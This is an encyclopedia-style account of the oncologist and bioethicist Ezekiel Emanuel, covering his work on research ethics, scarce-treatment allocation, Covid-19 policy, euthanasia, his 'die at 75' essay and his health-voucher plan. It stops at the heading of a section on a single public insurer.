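# Ezekiel J. Emanuel: career and ideas of an oncologist, bioethicist and health policy adviser

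## Who is Ezekiel Emanuel, and how did he come to join medicine with political philosophy?

Ezekiel J. Emanuel (born 1957) is an American oncologist and political philosopher who works in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, medical research and health policy. He founded the bioethics department at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. He later advised the Obama White House on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance, and has worked at the University of Pennsylvania since 2011. He has written about when research on people is ethical, who should get a treatment when it is scarce, how Americans should pay for care and, most recently, how much medical work machines should do.

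| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| Until 1997 | Faculty member, Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Boston |
| 1997–2011 | Founding chair, Department of Bioethics, NIH Clinical Center |
| 2009–2011 | Special adviser on health policy, White House Office of Management and Budget |
| 2011–2020 | Founding chair, Department of Medical Ethics and Health Policy, University of Pennsylvania |
| 2011 to now | Professor at the University of Pennsylvania; also its vice provost for global initiatives |
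| 2019 to now | Special adviser to the director-general of the World Health Organization |
| 2020 | Member of President-elect Biden's Covid-19 advisory board |

Emanuel chaired the Penn department from 2011 to 2020, according to *Hastings Center Recognizes Ezekiel J. Emanuel and Christine Grady* (2026), published by the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute. Some reference works still list him as chair, but the University of Pennsylvania's profile *Ezekiel J. Emanuel, M.D., PhD* does not include the position among his current titles. His NIH and White House years overlap because he kept the NIH chair until August 2011.

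### Training

Emanuel took a BA in chemistry at Amherst College in 1979 and an MSc in biochemistry at Oxford in 1981. He then studied for two doctorates at once at Harvard, finishing an MD in 1988 and a PhD in political philosophy in 1989. Harvard gave his dissertation the Toppan Prize for the best in political science. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of Penn's business school, he did his residency in internal medicine at Boston's Beth Israel Hospital and an oncology fellowship at Dana-Farber, where he then joined the faculty. He specialized in breast cancer.

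Emanuel continued to work in both medicine and political philosophy. In 1992 he signed a paper as a member of both Dana-Farber's division of cancer epidemiology and a Harvard programme on ethics and the professions. He thought the two subjects were connected because the hard questions of medical ethics were political questions, as he argued in his first book.

### *The Ends of Human Life*

Emanuel's dissertation became the book *The Ends of Human Life*, which Harvard University Press published in 1991. Lists that date it to 1998 give the year of a reprint. The subtitle, *Medical Ethics in a Liberal Polity*, uses "liberal" in its philosophical sense. A liberal state lets citizens decide for themselves what makes a life good and does not favor any of their answers.

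Emanuel argued that quarrels over life support, euthanasia and the division of medical resources never end because liberal political values prevent them from ending. He rejected the common explanation that new technology creates dilemmas faster than anyone can solve them. Medicine aims to treat the sick and relieve suffering, but these aims do not settle hard cases. Whether a feeding tube benefits a patient in a persistent vegetative state, for example, depends on what makes life worth having, and reasonable people disagree about that. Consent settles many such questions by leaving them to the patient, but this patient cannot speak, and consent does not help a public insurer choose between an expensive cancer drug and more care for children. Both decisions require a judgment about which lives and which years medicine is for, and a state that refuses on principle to rank ideas of the good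 life has given up the premise it needs to make that judgment.

Emanuel's remedy was liberal communitarianism, the view that political communities must agree on a shared idea of the good life, through democratic deliberation, before they can decide what medicine should provide. He imagined a federation of such communities, each working out its own laws and policies. One community might keep a patient on a feeding tube while another might not, and each could defend its rule to its own members.

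Liberals can answer that states stay neutral because citizens disagree about the good life and will go on disagreeing. A community that settles the matter by a vote imposes the winners' view on the losers, even on how they die. A federation reduces this problem because dissenters can move to a community that suits them better, but moving is hard for sick people. Lanham (1993), in *Briefly*, a review for the Catholic magazine *New Oxford Review*, also objected to the programme's scale, writing sarcastically, "All we have to do is deconstruct America." The book joined an active debate. Troyen Brennan published his own account of medical ethics in the liberal state in the same year, and *Liberalism, Communitarianism, and Medical Ethics* (1993) reviewed the two together.

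### The Medical Directive

A liberal can also reply that the problem of the silent patient is solvable, because people can write down, while they are well, their own idea of a life worth prolonging. Emanuel had helped design a tool for this, the Medical Directive, which he published in 1989 with Linda Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist who was then his wife. It is a form of advance directive, a document in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

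Advance directives began as simple requests to avoid life-prolonging treatment in undesirable conditions, as ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, recounts in a review of the literature. Such a request leaves a doctor guessing which conditions count. The Medical Directive instead describes specific illnesses, and the person chooses or refuses particular treatments in each. The researchers who tested it in *Advance directives for medical care* (1991) used four scenarios, and outpatients refused life-sustaining treatment at these rates:

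- coma with a chance of recovery, 57 percent
- dementia, 79 percent
- persistent vegetative state, 85 percent
- dementia with a terminal illness, 87 percent

The spread from 57 to 87 percent supports the design, since people's answers depended on the illness. The detail about treatments seems to have mattered less, because average refusals differed little between very different kinds of treatment. Age, self-rated health and other demographic features did not usefully predict what a given person would choose, which is a good reason to ask each person directly. People took a median of 14 minutes to complete the form.

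These were healthy or moderately ill people imagining a state they had never been in, and nobody knows how well such choices match what they would want once there. The other weakness is that few people had directives of any kind, even years later. *Hope for the Future* (2005) cites numerous studies in which only 20 to 30 percent of American adults had one.

### Four kinds of doctor

For patients who can still speak, the question is instead how far a doctor should shape their choices. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Emanuel and Emanuel described four ideal types of doctor and considered how each would deal with the same patient, a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimetre breast cancer that has not reached her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide.

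She has to decide on surgery and chemotherapy. Removing the lump and adding radiation gives the same survival as removing the whole breast, about 80 percent at ten years. Chemotherapy is the harder decision because individual studies of women with clear lymph nodes had suggested no gain in overall survival, while a review of all the studies suggested some gain.

| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's role | Advice on chemotherapy |
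|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and the same as the doctor's | Guardian | Have it; a few hard months are worth the possible extra years |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Technical expert | None; the doctor reports the findings and mentions that trials are open |
| Interpretive | Half-formed and in conflict | Counsellor | Skip it; it would take up months of an already disrupted life for a doubtful gain |
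| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | Friend or teacher | Enter a trial of it, for the good care and for the sake of later patients |

The three doctors who give advice all favour radiation. They disagree about chemotherapy, where the medical evidence does not settle the choice and the advice has to depend partly on a view about how she should live.

The Emanuels preferred the deliberative doctor. They mainly criticized the informative model, which they thought had come to dominate American bioethics and the law of consent since the 1970s. That model assumes that the patient knows what she wants and lacks only facts, but often she does not know. People also have what philosophers call second-order desires, desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. On the Emanuels' account, a person is autonomous when she has examined her values and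 stands by them, and she usually needs someone else's help to examine them. This applies the argument of the 1991 book to medical consultations, and the notes cite Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel and Charles Taylor, all usually counted among the communitarian critics of liberalism.

The liberal objection applies here too, and Emanuel and Emanuel raised it themselves. It holds that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, and that in a society with many incompatible values, the advice a woman received would depend on which doctor she saw. Emanuel and Emanuel replied that the deliberative doctor persuades rather than imposes, since the patient still makes the choice, and that patients already pick doctors for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who does few prenatal tests. The first reply is less convincing when the patient is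 frightened, and the second helps only people who can choose their doctor.

They allowed exceptions to the model. They thought doctors were right to be paternalistic in an emergency, and that simply providing information might be the best available approach in a walk-in clinic, where doctor and patient would meet only once. They also conceded that many doctors lacked the training for moral discussion, and they wanted a payment system that would stop penalising doctors for taking the time. The typology has lasted, and the Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* describes the paper as influential and sets out its four models.

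### Bioethics at the NIH

In 1997 Emanuel moved to the Clinical Center, the NIH's research hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, to start its bioethics department. Patients go there to take part in studies, so the department's work naturally centred on research ethics. The NIH Clinical Center's *Human Subjects' Protections* records that by January 2009 seven principal investigators were working on the ethics of human research. They included Emanuel, the nurse and bioethicist Christine Grady, David Wendler, and Alan Wertheimer, who had written a book on exploitation. They did philosophical analysis and ran empirical and educational projects, and they wanted their framework to help institutional review boards, the committees that must approve studies on people. The department also trained fellows. Grady took over as chair in 2012 and stayed until 2025.

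The best-known product of these years came early. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), began from the answer they expected most American researchers to give, informed consent, and called it inadequate. The existing codes did not fill the gap, in their view, because authors had written so many of them in response to a particular scandal. The Nuremberg Code, part of the judgment against Nazi physicians, covers consent and risk but leaves out fair selection and independent review. They drew seven requirements from the codes and the literature, in the order in which a researcher meets them:

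1. Value. The study could improve health or add important knowledge, and others will learn the results.
2. Scientific validity. The methods can answer the question, with enough participants to do so.
3. Fair selection. Researchers choose participants for scientific reasons, and do not load risk on the vulnerable or reserve promising studies for the privileged.
4. Favourable risk-benefit ratio. Researchers minimise risks and enhance benefits, and the benefits to participants and society justify the risks that remain.
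5. Independent review. People with no tie to the study can approve, change or stop it.
6. Informed consent. Participants understand the study and join voluntarily.
7. Respect for participants. Researchers protect their privacy, watch over their welfare, let them withdraw, and tell them what the study found.

The list is meant to guard against exploitation. Research puts some people at risk for the good of others, and a worthless or badly designed study puts them at risk with no benefit to anyone.

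One of their test cases came from cancer care. Around 1990, investigators randomly assigned patients whose chemotherapy caused vomiting to receive either a placebo or one of a new class of anti-nausea drugs, including ondansetron, although older drugs already worked in part. Emanuel and colleagues found that these trials failed three of the seven requirements. The trials lacked value because no doctor was treating such patients with placebos, so the useful question was whether the new drugs worked better than the old ones. They also lacked validity because a fair comparison requires real disagreement among experts about which treatment is better, and nobody seriously believed that the new drugs were no better than a placebo. A better design was available, since other teams were already running trials against active drugs.

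Defenders of the trials had said that vomiting passes and does no permanent harm. But one group of investigators had justified its trial by describing how badly uncontrolled vomiting harms patients, and the protocols provided "rescue" medication for those who kept vomiting. So the trials failed on risk too. Signed consent forms would not have changed this, which is the article's clearest support for the claim that consent is not enough.

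A second case tested the claim that the requirements hold everywhere. American regulators had approved a rotavirus vaccine, but it left the market because it caused a bowel obstruction called intussusception in about 1 child in 10,000. Emanuel and colleagues considered whether researchers could still test it in poor countries. In the United States, rotavirus killed fewer than 5 children in a million, so the vaccine would cause at least 20 obstructions for each death it prevented. In some developing countries, rotavirus killed nearly 1 child in 200, so the vaccine would prevent about 50 deaths for each obstruction if it were fully effective, or 40 if it were 80 percent effective. Emanuel and colleagues argued that the same standard applied to different facts in the two settings, so a trial that was unethical in the United States could be ethical in those countries, provided that local children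 would get the vaccine if it worked.

They overstated one point in the abstract, where they called meeting all seven requirements "necessary and sufficient" but also wrote that informed consent is not necessary. In the body of the article, they more carefully describe consent and independent review as procedures that protect deeper values, and they accept that researchers may sometimes waive consent, for instance when testing an emergency treatment on unconscious patients. They write that the list should be sufficient for "the vast majority" of studies. The framework also lacks a method for weighing knowledge gained by society against risk to a participant who gains nothing. Early safety trials depend on that judgment, and they acknowledged that no settled method exists. Practitioners still adopted the list. The NIH Clinical Center based its public guidance on research ethics largely on the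 article, and Meade's *Seven requirements for ethical clinical research?*, written for a professional association in research ethics, calls it seminal.

### A duty to take part in research

The deliberative doctor Emanuel described in 1992 offered altruism as one reason to join a trial. In *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer went further and argued that joining is a duty, rejecting the usual view that volunteers do more than they are morally required to do.

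Medical knowledge, they reasoned, is a public good in the economist's sense, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can practically keep people from benefiting. Public goods tend to run short because people benefit whether or not they contribute. Society deals with this by compelling people to contribute, as with catalytic converters on cars, by paying them, or by relying on a shared sense of duty, as with voting. Research needs participants as well as money, and since everyone benefits from the knowledge, everyone should do their fair share of participating.

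They distinguished this from two older arguments. A general duty to do good would demand far too much and would not single out research from other good causes. The charge of free riding does not fit either. A neighbour who refuses to help pay for a speed hump leaves the others with a bigger bill, but a patient who refuses a trial only withholds a contribution to future knowledge, without adding to the burden on those already in it.

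Other obligations, a religious objection or an excessive burden can override the duty. The state may not enforce it, researchers must still obtain consent, and participants may withdraw without penalty. The duty would change the default, so that people would need a good reason to refuse rather than a good reason to agree, as they do now.

The bioethicist Stuart Rennie attacked arguments of this kind in 2011. According to Maranto's summary in *Ethical Imaginaries* (2011), he argued that a moral reason to do something does not amount to a duty to do it, and that people can support research in other ways, such as by giving money. He also doubted that research serves the public as reliably as the argument requires, because drug companies choose many of the questions, and researchers, their institutions and the industry would be the first to gain from a "duty" to take part.

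Schaefer and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They argued that money is no substitute for participation, because a shortage of participants delays trials more than a shortage of funds does. They cited an estimate that raising the share of cancer patients who join trials from 5 to 10 percent would cut the usual study time from about four years to one. On industry research, they argued that the knowledge of whether a drug works is open to everyone even when the drug is patented, though they granted that an unpublished result is not a public good.

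That concession supports Rennie's case more than the authors seem to have noticed. If the duty depends on results that are worth having and will be published, patients need to know which trials qualify. The authors rely on review boards for this, but the boards judge one protocol at a time and have no say over what companies choose to study. The same premises also fit a weaker conclusion, that everyone owes something to the public goods they live on but may choose which to support. The authors objected that a large gift to charity does not excuse anyone from recycling. That is true, but recycling takes very little effort, while a trial can involve blood draws, scans and some risk.

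### Penn and the Founders' Award

Emanuel left the NIH in 2011 for the University of Pennsylvania, where he was founding chair of the Department of Medical Ethics and Health Policy until 2020. He holds a university professorship with appointments in the medical school and in Wharton, the business school, and he co-directs the Healthcare Transformation Institute. He has published more than 350 articles and chapters and written or edited 16 books. The University of Pennsylvania calls him the most widely cited bioethicist in history, while the Hastings Center says only that his work is among the most cited.

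His honours include a lifetime achievement award from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the 2018 Dan David Prize, and election to the National Academy of Medicine and, in 2026, to the American Philosophical Society. On 28 May 2026 the Hastings Center named him and Christine Grady that year's recipients of its Bioethics Founders' Award for sustained contributions to the field. Grady was his co-author on the seven requirements and his successor at the NIH. The center's president, Vardit Ravitsky, also praised the two as mentors, many of whose younger colleagues now hold leading posts.

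## How does he think about scarce treatment, dying and old age?

In his 1991 book, Emanuel argued that nobody can divide up medical resources without judging which lives and which years of life medicine is for. He and two colleagues from the NIH bioethics department made that judgment in detail in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009). They considered who should get a life-saving treatment, such as a donated heart or a pandemic vaccine, when there is not enough for everyone who needs it.

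### The complete lives system

They reviewed eight simple principles and judged some incomplete and others flawed. A lottery is incomplete because it gives the same chance to a person who would gain 40 years and a person who would gain four months, but it can still be useful alongside other principles. A flawed principle takes into account something that should not matter, such as wealth, and makes any system that includes it flawed too.

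| Principle | Attraction | Problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Equal chances; hard to corrupt | Ignores every difference between patients | Keep |
| First come, first served | Needs little information | Favours people with money, connections and time to queue | Reject |
| Sickest first | Rescues people in immediate danger | Ignores how well they will do, and who will be as sick later | Reject |
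| Youngest first | Helps those who have had the least life | Puts babies ahead of everyone; ignores prognosis | Keep |
| Save the most lives | Every life counts | Ignores how long people have lived or will live | Keep |
| Prognosis | More years of life are better than fewer | Ignores who gets the years | Keep |
| Instrumental value | Protects people who can save others | Open to abuse | Keep for public health emergencies |
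| Reciprocity | Rewards past sacrifice, such as donating an organ | Requires intrusive inquiries | Only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

Emergency rooms treat the sickest first, and the American organ allocation system gave weight to both rejected principles. Persad and colleagues thought that treating the sickest first makes sense only when a shortage is temporary and doctors can save the other patients later. Livers are always scarce, so giving one to someone in sudden liver failure means withholding it from a person with slowly worsening disease, who may be worse off when his own liver fails. Both principles also encouraged cheating, since well-off patients joined several waiting lists and some transplant centres misreported how sick their patients were.

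The complete lives system combines the five principles marked "keep". Under it, a person's chance of treatment rises through childhood, is highest between about 15 and 40, and then falls. Old people get a lower chance because they have already had many years of life. Small children have had the fewest, so the youngest-first principle alone would favour them, but Persad and colleagues thought the death of a 20-year-old worse than the death of a two-month-old. Other people have raised and educated the 20-year-old, and she has made plans that she needs a full life to carry out. Persad and colleagues counted the upbringing that a person of a given age is entitled to, whether or not she received it, so a poor teenager ranks equally with a rich one.

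Suppose that one donor heart becomes available and three patients need it.

| Patient | Age now | Age at death with the heart | Position under the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 80 | Sickest, and first on the list |
| B | 20 | 25 | Second |
| C | 35 | 75 | Third |

The youngest-first principle favours B, and prognosis favours C, who would gain 40 years. The heart should go to C, the only patient whose life would be cut short without it but complete with it. A has already lived 68 years, and five more years would not be enough for B to carry out her plans. The heart would save one life whoever received it, and the patients are too different for a lottery.

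In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel responded to cases from two critics, the philosophers Kerstein and Bognar. Given a choice between an infant who would live to 80 and a 20-year-old who would live five more years, they chose the infant, although their system generally ranks 20-year-olds higher. They were less sure about choosing between one 20-year-old who would gain four years and two 55-year-olds who would gain two years each. They leaned towards the 20-year-old but thought a lottery might be appropriate.

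Kerstein and Bognar proposed a formula for such cases that compares the ratio of life-years each choice would save with the ratio of lives, and goes by whichever is larger. Persad and colleagues tested it on a choice between saving two people for 30 years each and saving 80 people for a week each. The two would gain 60 years in total and the 80 about 1.6 years, a ratio of 37.5 to 1. But the 80 outnumber the two by 40 to 1, so the formula favours giving 80 people one more week. This is a good argument against the formula, but it does not give a transplant service the rule it needs to rank patients.

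### Does the system discriminate?

The authors expected to be accused of age discrimination, and replied that age differs from race or sex because everyone passes through every age, and every 65-year-old was once 25. They argued that giving a 65-year-old lower priority is ageist if the reason is a stereotype, but not if the reason is that he has already lived more years. The reply works well for people who live under the system all their lives, but less well for someone who is 65 when it begins, because he loses priority now and never had it at 25.

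That argument does not answer the charge of disability discrimination, because disability, unlike age, is not a stage everyone passes through. Persad and colleagues responded to that charge by leaving out quality of life. Many health systems use quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year with an impairment counts for less than a year in full health. On one British scale, ten years with moderately impaired mobility counted as 8.5 healthy years. They objected to this weighting because a person used to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. However, their system still counts prognosis, so a disability that shortens life lowers a patient's priority.

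They also called it premature to apply the system to health care as a whole. Refusing a heart to one patient makes it available to another, they argued, whereas a shortage of money can be met from other sources. Opponents of health reform still used the paper in the "death panel" attacks of 2009.

### Ventilators and beds in 2020

In March 2020 American hospitals faced the prospect of a shortage of this kind. The country had just under 68,400 intensive care beds for adults and about 62,000 full-featured ventilators. Even if only 5 percent of Americans caught Covid-19, by one estimate, 960,000 would need intensive care. Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, published that month in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made six recommendations:

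1. Maximise benefits, above all by saving the most lives.
2. Give priority to health workers and others who keep essential services running.
3. Choose between patients with similar prospects by lottery, and never by order of arrival.
4. Change the rules with the treatment and the evidence.
5. Use participation in Covid-19 research as a tiebreaker.
6. Treat patients with Covid-19 and patients with other illnesses by the same rules.

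It followed from the first recommendation, Emanuel and his colleagues held, that doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to save another with a better prognosis, even without the first patient's consent. They said hospitals should warn patients of this on admission. Several earlier guidelines agreed that this is not killing. Emanuel and his colleagues expected withdrawing ventilators to be traumatic for clinicians and thought some would refuse. They wanted triage officers or committees to decide, so that no doctor at the bedside had to do so alone.

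"Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19" (2020) gave youth less weight than Emanuel's 2009 paper had. It gave younger patients priority only where that also maximised benefits, and used length of life mainly to choose between patients with similar chances of survival. This could still favour the young for ventilators, because they are more likely to recover. Older people came directly after health workers and first responders for vaccines, because they were far more likely to die of the disease.

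### Sharing vaccines between countries

Later that year Emanuel turned to the division of vaccines among countries. In *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) accepted that a government may favour its own citizens, up to a point. Once a country has enough vaccine to keep each infected person from infecting more than one other on average, they argued, it should release further doses to countries that cannot manage this. Their Fair Priority Model then distributes doses in three phases:

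1. Prevent early deaths. Doses go where each one saves the most years of life.
2. Limit economic and social damage as well. The measures now also include poverty and national income.
3. End community spread. Countries with the highest transmission rates come first.

The first phase measures every death against one standard life expectancy table, based on the lowest death rates in the world. A death at 30 therefore counts the same in Peru as in Japan, and people do not lose priority because life expectancy in their country is low.

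The World Health Organization had proposed a simpler rule, which the international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX adopted. Each country would get doses in proportion to its population, starting with enough for 3 percent of its people and continuing until every country had covered 20 percent. Emanuel and colleagues objected that countries of the same size can suffer very different amounts of harm, and that nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population instead of by the number of people with HIV.

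*Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* (Manriquez Roa, Holzer and colleagues, 2021) cites COVAX's first shipment to Ghana, in February 2021, as an example.

| Country | Population | Covid-19 cases | Covid-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 30 million | 86,000 | 700 |
| Peru | 32 million | 1.4 million | 48,000 |

Peru's death rate was more than 60 times Ghana's, and they concluded that the Fair Priority Model would have put Peru first. One of them, Florencia Luna, also co-wrote the model. The comparison gives their conclusion some support but doesn't prove it, because the model is based on the future deaths a dose would prevent, and these figures are for past deaths.

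Some of the experts whom Manriquez Roa and colleagues interviewed defended the population rule as a way to persuade countries to join, including those that paid for their own doses. The bigger problem was a shortage of doses, which no allocation formula could have made up for. By autumn 2021 COVAX had shipped about 330 million doses and was going to miss its target of two billion for the year, and 98 percent of people in low-income countries remained unvaccinated.

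The British philosopher John Harris (2020) attacked the model's basic measure in *Combatting Covid-19*. He argued that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, whether they are 17 or 70. On this view, every unwanted death is premature, and a policy that counts years instead of people fails to show equal concern for the old.

Harris's criticism is partly mistaken, because he wrote as though the model sends vaccines to the young. It counts the years of life that each dose saves, which depend on the risk of death as well as on age. Suppose a 30-year-old has 60 years left and an 80-year-old has ten. If the vaccine works equally well in both, the 80-year-old still gets priority if her risk of dying is more than six times as high, and with Covid-19 the gap was far wider. The deeper disagreement, over whether to count lives or years of life, remains.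 Persad and colleagues had asked in 2009 whether to save one 20-year-old for 60 years or three 70-year-olds for ten years each, and found the answer unclear. If each life counts once, as Harris wants, the three 70-year-olds should be saved.

### Advising Biden, and the "new normal"

In November 2020, President-elect Biden named Emanuel to his transition's Covid-19 Advisory Board, a group of doctors and public health experts. The board could brief Biden and his staff, consult state and local officials, and help plan the new administration's first weeks. It had no power over federal agencies, which still answered to President Trump, and its work ended when Biden took office in January 2021.

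A year later Emanuel and five other former members publicly urged Biden to change course in three articles in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the first, Emanuel, Michael Osterholm and Céline Gounder argued that the virus would not disappear and that the government needed a goal other than eliminating it. They proposed counting Covid-19 together with influenza and other respiratory viruses, and reserving emergency measures for times when the weekly total exceeded that of the worst week of a bad flu season, about 35,000 hospital admissions and 3,000 deaths. Covid-19 alone had killed more than 7,000 Americans in one week of December 2021, so they were not declaring the emergency over. The articles also called for better data, cheap and plentiful tests, good masks, cleaner indoor air, and new vaccines and treatments.

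The proposal extends the sixth recommendation of 2020, that patients' claims should not depend on their disease. But the limit describes what Americans already tolerate from influenza, and people can reasonably ask whether they should.

### Against legalising euthanasia

Emanuel has long opposed legalising euthanasia, in which a doctor gives a lethal drug, and assisted suicide, in which the doctor supplies the drug and the patient takes it. Many people support legalisation because they imagine a dying patient in unbearable pain. In the 1990s he set out to learn whether pain was the reason patients asked for help to die.

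He and his colleagues surveyed 155 cancer patients, 355 oncologists and 193 members of the public, and published the results in *The Lancet* in 1996. About two-thirds of the patients and of the public accepted euthanasia or assisted suicide for someone in constant pain, but patients who were in pain themselves were more likely to reject it. Depressed and distressed patients were more likely to have discussed it seriously or hoarded drugs. Nearly one oncologist in seven had carried out euthanasia or assisted suicide. In a later survey of 988 terminally ill patients, about 60 percent supported legal euthanasia or assisted suicide in principle, but only about 11 percent had seriously considered it for themselves. Half of those had changed their minds by a second interview some months later.

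In "Whose Right to Die?", a 1997 essay in *The Atlantic*, Emanuel argued from such findings that if depression and fear drive most requests to die, doctors should treat those first. He also argued that legalisation would make a lethal drug an ordinary option, and that tired families, busy doctors and cost-conscious insurers would then find it easier to steer patients towards it than to provide good care. He accepted that ending a life might be right in rare and desperate cases, but wanted it to remain illegal so that a doctor who did it would have to justify the act.

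The surveys show that pain is not the main reason patients ask to die, but they do not show that treating depression would remove the wish. There is less support for the prediction about pressure on vulnerable people. In 2016, Emanuel and three colleagues reviewed the evidence from places with legal euthanasia or assisted suicide. They found that the typical patient was older, white and well educated, and saw no sign of widespread abuse. A patient who is not depressed and has thought it over can also object that his own request should not depend on why other people ask.

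### "Why I Hope to Die at 75"

Emanuel was 57 when *The Atlantic* published his best-known essay in 2014. Its title suggests a wish for an early death, but his plan was to stop prolonging his life after 75. The argument has five premises:

1. Longer life has brought more years of poor health. Medicine has slowed dying more than it has slowed ageing, as The ASCO Post summarised the point. The Patriot Post's *Dr. Emanuel's Death Wish* (2014), a hostile column, picked out two of his figures: half of people over 80 have functional limitations, and one in three Americans aged 85 or more has Alzheimer's disease.
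2. Creativity and productivity fade. He cited research in which creative work peaks around 40 to 45 and then slowly declines.
3. Old parents weigh on their children, by needing care and by continuing to judge and overshadow them.
4. A long decline changes how others remember a person. They recall someone "feeble, ineffectual, even pathetic", in a passage that The Billfold's *Life and Health at 75* (2014) reprinted.
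5. By 75 he will have had a complete life, with his work done and his children grown.

He concluded that "living too long is also a loss", and said that after 75 he would accept care that relieved suffering but nothing meant to extend his life. He ruled out screening tests, heart surgery and cancer treatment. MIT Technology Review reported that he also ruled out antibiotics and vaccinations.

He did not plan to kill himself or ask a doctor to do it. Live Science's *'I Hope to Die at 75'* noted that he still strongly opposed legalising either practice. He wrote that he was not proposing 75 as a limit for other people or as a way to save money, and he reserved the right to change his mind.

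Critics doubted that the view was as personal as he said. AlterNet's *The Atlantic Monthly's Weird Deathwish Article Is an Insult to the Elderly* accused him of drifting from his own preference to a general ethic. His wording supports the charge, since he wrote of "our" creativity and asked "whether our consumption is worth our contribution". Alex Smith, a physician who writes about geriatrics, summarised the essay fairly but said his first reaction was that it fed every ageist stereotype.

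The figures are also a weak basis for choosing 75. On those figures, half of people over 80 have no functional limitations, and most people of 85 do not have Alzheimer's. In 2009 Emanuel and his co-authors had refused to rank lives by quality because people adapt to disability and go on valuing their lives, as he may himself at 80.

The essay also changed what a complete life meant in his work. Persad and colleagues had used the idea only to choose between people when a treatment was scarce. They contrasted their system with the belief that people should accept a complete life as a natural limit even when there is enough treatment for everyone. In 2014 Emanuel adopted something close to that belief for himself. His refusal of antibiotics, for example, would not free a dose for someone else, because antibiotics are not scarce.

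### *Eat Your Ice Cream*

Emanuel had not changed his mind by 2019, according to Advisory Board's *'Why I hope to die at 75,' revisited* (2019). In 2026 he published *Eat Your Ice Cream*, a book of six rules for a long and healthy life. Michigan Public's *Eat your ice cream for a long, healthy life?* (2026) describes the first four: avoid serious dangers such as climbing Everest, talk to people, keep learning, and eat a balanced diet that you enjoy. The other two concern exercise and sleep. He told the radio programme Chicago's Morning Answer that two and a half hours of exercise a week is enough. In the book he criticises the wellness industry, which he thinks sells people complicated ways to gain very little.

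Emanuel can consistently hope to die at 75 and give such advice, because most of it concerns living well before then. Gounder, who had served with him on the Biden board, reported in *The Inside Scoop on Longevity* in 2026 that he stood by the age and that he fears dementia rather than death. His one exception is that he would now take a Covid-19 vaccine after 75 to lower his risk of death, hospital treatment and complications, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *FIVE QUESTIONS*.

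The reasoning behind this exception also favours flu vaccines and antibiotics, because influenza and pneumonia can put old people in hospital and leave survivors weaker. He has since told Chicago's Morning Answer that he meant only that he did not want his body to outlast his brain, but in the 2014 essay he also wrote about creativity, his children and how people would remember him. If dementia is his reason, turning 75, as he will in 2032, is a poor test for it. An instruction to stop treatment if he develops dementia would fit his fear better, and the Medical Directive he helped to design in 1989 lets people write one.

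## What did he propose for American health care, and what did he do in the Obama White House?

Before 2010, how an American got health insurance depended mostly on age, income and job. Most working people had it through an employer, and the government did not tax the premiums as pay. The federal Medicare programme covered 41 million Americans aged 65 and over. Another 50 million had Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, or similar public cover. Everyone else had to buy a policy on their own, and in most states insurers could refuse people with a history of illness. The Hamilton Project, a programme of the Brookings Institution, put the number of uninsured Americans at about 45 million in 2005.

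### Vouchers for everyone

In *Healthcare, Guaranteed* (2008), Emanuel proposed to replace nearly all of this. He had developed the plan with Victor Fuchs, a health economist at Stanford. Emanuel and Fuchs (2007), in *A Comprehensive Cure*, described how it would work:

1. Every household gets a voucher that entitles it to join a private health plan. The voucher is not a sum of money to spend on doctors' bills.
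2. The household chooses a plan on a regional exchange, a regulated insurance market, usually from five to eight on offer. The exchange assigns a plan to anyone who does not choose.
3. Every plan accepts all applicants and offers the same benefits, modelled on those of members of Congress, with small copayments and no deductible.
4. A regional board pays the plan a fixed sum for each member, and more for older or sicker members, so that insurers gain little by avoiding them.
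5. People who want extras, such as a wider choice of doctors, buy them with taxed income.

A value-added tax of 10 to 12 percent on purchases would pay for the vouchers and nothing else, so Congress would have to raise the tax to make the benefits more generous. Employer insurance would lose its tax exemption, and Emanuel and Fuchs expected firms to drop it and raise wages instead. Medicare and Medicaid would take no new members. Emanuel and Fuchs thought everyone would be in the voucher system within about fifteen years. That looks too quick for Medicare, because they expected deaths to shrink its membership by only 5 or 6 percent a year, which would leave about 40 to 45 percent of members after fifteen years unless many chose to switch.

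A National Health Board, modelled on the Federal Reserve, would define the standard benefits. Its members would serve terms of about ten years and be insulated from lobbyists and annual budget fights. In his 1991 book Emanuel had left such decisions to democratic deliberation, but here he gave most of them to appointed experts and left Congress to set the tax rate.

Emanuel and Fuchs calculated that insuring everyone outside Medicare would have cost $828 billion in 2005, including $50 billion for the greater needs of people who were on Medicaid or had no insurance. Private insurance and Medicaid, excluding nursing homes, cost $954 billion that year. They attributed the $126 billion difference partly to lower marketing and administrative costs. But part of it came from giving some workers less generous insurance than they already had, and the estimate leaves out what those workers would spend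 to make up the loss.

Health Beat's *A Fresh Look at Healthcare Reform; Part II of II* calculated the effect on a family that earned $50,000 and spent all of it. The family would pay about $5,000 in VAT and receive insurance worth more than $12,500. But a family that already had good insurance through an employer would come out ahead only if its wages rose by more than the new tax.

### Why not a single public insurer?

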